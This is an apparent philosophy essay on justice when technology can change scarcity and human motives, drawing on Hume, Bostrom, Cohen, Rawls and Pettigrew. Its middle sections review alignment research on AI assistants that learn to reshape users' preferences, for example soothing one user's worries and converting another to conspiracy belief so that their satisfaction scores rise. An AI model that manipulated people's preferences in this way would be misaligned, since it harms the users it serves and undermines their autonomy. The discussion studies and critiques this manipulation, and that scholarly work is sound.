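Someone who refuses a pill that would end her love for babies judges the change by her current motives. If she took it, she would not miss that love. A society would face the same difficulty on a large scale if it used computed reflection to direct a very powerful technology. The reflectors might choose rules that suit scarcity and selfishness, even though the technology carrying out their choice might be able to end both.

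### When property has no use

In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume described what would become of justice if such conditions changed. By justice he mostly meant respect for property and promises. He imagined that nature gave everyone more than they could want, without any work. Nobody would bother to call a thing "mine", because anyone who lost it could take another just as good. People already treat air this way, and in some dry countries they own the water but not the land, which is plentiful.

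Hume also imagined that goods stayed as scarce as they are but people changed. If everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, a farmer wouldn't need a fence or a promise from his neighbour, because the neighbour would already want to help him. Families come close to this. Enthusiasts have often tried to hold everything in common, but according to Hume they went back to private property when their selfishness returned.

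In extreme scarcity, property rules stop being useful because respecting them no longer keeps people alive. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it. Hume doubted that anyone would call it a crime to divide bread equally in a famine, even by force. He concluded that the rules of justice "depend entirely on the particular state and condition, in which men are placed".

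Cohen could accept all three cases. Hume thought that justice has merit only because it is useful to the public. If so, a principle about serving the public explains why scarcity matters, and that principle holds in paradise, in the famine and in ordinary life. Only the property rules lapse, and Cohen would call them rules of regulation. He might add that people who share the last bread equally seem to follow a principle of fairness that does not depend on property.

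But Hume also gave a good reason not to ignore the facts. He imagined a rational creature who knew nothing about human nature and had to choose rules of property. It would probably give the most to the most virtuous, and society would fall apart because people could never agree on who was most virtuous. He thought the case for equal shares was stronger, since the poor would gain much more satisfaction than the rich lost. But because some people are more skilled and work harder than others, the shares would soon become unequal again, and a government that held those people back to prevent this would make everyone poor. This is close to the argument for incentives that Cohen attacked. It takes motives as given, which was reasonable when nobody could change them quickly.

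Another of Hume's cases suggests a danger in letting justice depend on facts that somebody can change. He thought that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to resist, we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. A strong group could then escape the demands of justice by making everyone else powerless. It would wrong its victims while doing so, since they could still resist, but on his view their equally powerless grandchildren would have no claim of justice against it.

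### What stays scarce in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) takes seriously the prospect of what he calls a solved world, in which machines have made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose and human nature is "fully malleable". Some things would still be scarce there. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he describes two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first will want a longer one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. The contest would continue even with the kind of abundance Hume imagined, but it would end if one of them stopped wanting to win. So a reflection that treated scarcity as changeable and motives as fixed would still need rules for people who compete over status.

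Other values might not survive. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom worries less about people losing their jobs than about "deep redundancy", in which even their efforts to improve themselves become pointless. Tiny robots could keep a woman fit while she slept, and a machine could edit a language into her brain, so she would have no practical reason to run or study.

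In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom lists what would remain. People could have great pleasure, including pleasure in beauty or understanding. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would come from other people. If a bride wants her friend to write the wedding speech himself, no machine can do it for him. Bostrom also suspects that there are "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, which we now overlook because of urgent needs.

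Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not say how to weigh these pleasures against the meaning people might lose. On one theory of meaning that Bostrom discusses, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough.

Reflectors who grew up with scarcity may be badly placed to settle this. They may value being useful partly because people have always needed one another's work, and may hardly notice the quiet values. Mason worried that people who imagine plenty do not work out whom to help in a shortage. The problem here is the reverse, because people who know only shortage have to say what would matter in plenty. Bostrom observes that our goals depend so much on our present situation that a very different life can seem like somebody else's.

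### Systems that change the people they serve

Motives are harder than scarcity to treat as changeable, because people also use them to make judgments. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her fast food, though this might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

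Engineers usually model what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores the results of each action. Carroll and colleagues let this rule change. In their model, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action and θₜ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change either. A person in cognitive state θ scores events with her own function, R_θ. Her earlier and later selves may score the same event differently, and the model does not settle which score to use.

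For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system showed him one he would become a believer and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time breaks even after two exposures and comes out ahead after three, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable, as when a boy hates his first swimming lesson but loves all the later ones.

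They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the system can permanently change a person. If the change would make her long-run average score higher than it could otherwise be, a system that adds up her scores and plans far enough ahead will change her. Making the system plan only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would not prevent clickbait, which raises the score immediately.

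Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
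| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, one step ahead | Still allows quick tricks and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Somebody must choose that self |
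| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | May permit only inaction |

They class CEV as a privileged reward. Relying instead on the person's original standards does not protect Derek, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. By his original standards, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though his later self would score every step at −10.

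ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is more cautious. Let π be a plan, π₀ the plan of doing nothing and EU_θ(π) the total score that a person in state θ expects from π. The plan is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could reach.

The system picks an acceptable plan such that no other acceptable plan is better for some selves and worse for none. Bob's original self objects to his conversion, so the system leaves him alone. But doing nothing is always acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it may be the only acceptable plan.

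The test also becomes stricter as the system becomes more powerful. If the system could turn Bob into almost anyone, it would have to satisfy all the people he might become, including some whom nobody would want to create. If human nature were fully malleable, some possible self would probably object to almost any help.

### Which changes are legitimate

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should limit how they do it. On their account, a person has several layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who she is, and general values. A system should improve her well-being without setting these layers too much against one another. If D(t) measures how far they disagree at time t, the system must keep

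D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε,

where γ lets later conflicts count for less and ε is the most conflict it may allow.

This permits more than ParetoUD, but a system could satisfy it in quite different ways. If a selfish man wishes he were kinder, the system could reduce the conflict by helping him become kinder or by getting rid of the wish. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the changes on reflection and to be protected against manipulation, which may rule out getting rid of the wish. The designers still have to decide whose reflection counts. They also have to decide what well-being is, since the system can only estimate it.

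According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an AI should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, so designers need to know what caused each change. A person's later answer may deserve more weight than her earlier one if she changed her mind after thinking more carefully, but less if she was tired and skipped half the information. This is sensible advice for small changes, but it helps less when the change alters what she counts as careful thought. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing values from single users to whole populations, where values also shift between generations and after sudden changes in people's circumstances.

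### Choosing for a later self

People faced such choices long before AI existed. A woman deciding whether to have a child may expect motherhood to change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change our values "personally transformative". In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses how to choose when we expect our values to change. He rejects three ways to avoid the problem: denying that a person's values really change, appealing to higher-order values, and supposing that there is one correct set of values for everyone.

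He proposes instead that she give each of her selves some weight and choose by the weighted average of their values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, a short statement of the view, compares this to deciding for a group. Her future selves should count because they will live with the choice. Her past selves should perhaps count too, because they made sacrifices to put her where she is.

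A policy that nudges people into a decision is not legitimate just because they approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew reports an objection by Paul and Sunstein that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Similarly, Bob the believer would thank the system that converted him.

### Pay when motives can change

In the earlier pay example, the talented earned 20 and the rest 12, but a change of motives would let everyone get 16. If changing motives cost 2 per person each year, perhaps for a different kind of schooling, everyone would get 14.

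If reflection holds motives fixed, the only options are (10, 10) and (20, 12), and the difference principle selects (20, 12). If motives can change, (14, 14) is also available, and the difference principle selects it because the worst off get 14 instead of 12. The principle favours changing motives at any cost below 4 each. But the total falls from 32 to 28, so someone who wanted to maximize average income would leave motives as they are.

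The talented may judge the change differently before and after it. Suppose a talented man now cares only about his own income, so he values the unequal arrangement at 20 and the equal one at 14. After the change, every unit he earns above the others bothers him as much as losing a unit would. He earns 8 more than they do under the unequal arrangement, so he then values it at 20 − 8 = 12 and the equal one still at 14. He would have opposed the change beforehand but is glad of it afterwards.

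On Pettigrew's approach, let w be the weight of his present self and 1 − w the weight of his changed self. If their scores are comparable, the unequal arrangement is worth 20w + 12(1 − w) = 12 + 8w to him, and the equal one is worth 14. The change is better for him only if w is less than a quarter, so with equal weights he should stay as he is. Cardiff University gives a reason to give both selves some weight, but neither that reason nor the incomes settles whether his present self should get a fifth of the weight or a half. The designers would have to defend a weight on moral grounds.

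### Four rules for changeable facts

Designers could freeze the facts on the day the machine starts. This is predictable and gives the machine less reason to produce people who are easier to please. But it would keep the pay at (20, 12) even if the talented later became willing to work hard for equal pay. If Bob was already a believer on that day, the machine would bring him back to his belief whenever he began to doubt. Updating the facts every year might not help, since Bob, still a believer because of the machine, would ask for the same treatment again.

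If the designers treated every changeable fact as open to change, the machine's options would include ending shortages, selfishness and even the love of babies. To make everyone approve of how society divides income, it might make the talented more generous or make the rest content with 12, whichever was easier. The designers would need a principle to determine which motives the machine may alter, and that principle could not depend on approval that the machine can produce.

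Requiring endorsement both before and after a change would protect Bob, who objects beforehand, and Derek, who objects afterwards. Yudkowsky calls a preference like Derek's "muddle", and gives the example of someone who would want a banana tomorrow only if he did not have one. But the rule lets people who benefit from an injustice veto its end. A slave owner could refuse a change of heart even if he expected to be ashamed of himself after it. The rule's result also depends on which question people answer. In the pay example, the talented man would refuse if we asked which arrangement he preferred for himself. If we asked which was just and he sincerely accepted the difference principle, he would have to choose (14, 14).

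Yudkowsky suggests a less strict rule for selves we cannot yet understand, which would let them stop an action more easily than require one. If our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but not a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. This rule makes some irreversible mistakes less likely, but it can also delay a change that people badly need, and the delay harms those who are hungry now.

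Finally, the machine could state the facts that each of its conclusions depends on. For the pay example, it would report that the difference principle favours (20, 12) if motives stay as they are, (16, 16) if they change without cost, and (14, 14) if the change costs 2 each. It would also report who would approve of the change, and when. As in the storm case, people could reconsider when the facts changed. But they could not learn from the report whether to change their motives, and a full report would need a great many conditions.

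### What Cohen, a Rawlsian and Estlund could accept

Cohen could accept frozen facts as a basis for rules of regulation, but not for justice. Conditional conclusions would suit him better, because a principle that explained every entry in the report would not depend on the motives that vary between them. He would also question the 2 units of cost, because the talented could agree tomorrow to work hard for equal pay, without special schooling, and everyone would then have 16.

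A Rawlsian could let the parties in the original position know that motives can change and what people would have to give up to change them, since this would be a general fact about people, like the others they know. If a party did not know whether her client was talented, she could be sure the client would get 14 after the change, but without it the client might get only 12. The reasoning that led her to the difference principle would therefore lead her to accept the change. The talented would have no special veto behind the veil, though Rawls's requirement of stability would make everyone's approval afterwards important. But if the machine could end scarcity altogether, the circumstances of justice would no longer hold, and the parties would have little left to divide.

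Estlund could also use frozen facts for planning, but the slave owner's refusal is a bad fact and would not make slavery any less unjust. He would not have to treat every motive as open to change, since he allows that some attachments are reasonable. He could give the need for consent a narrower role, as a limit on what a machine may do to a person's mind, much as he limits what a state may do to cure bigots.
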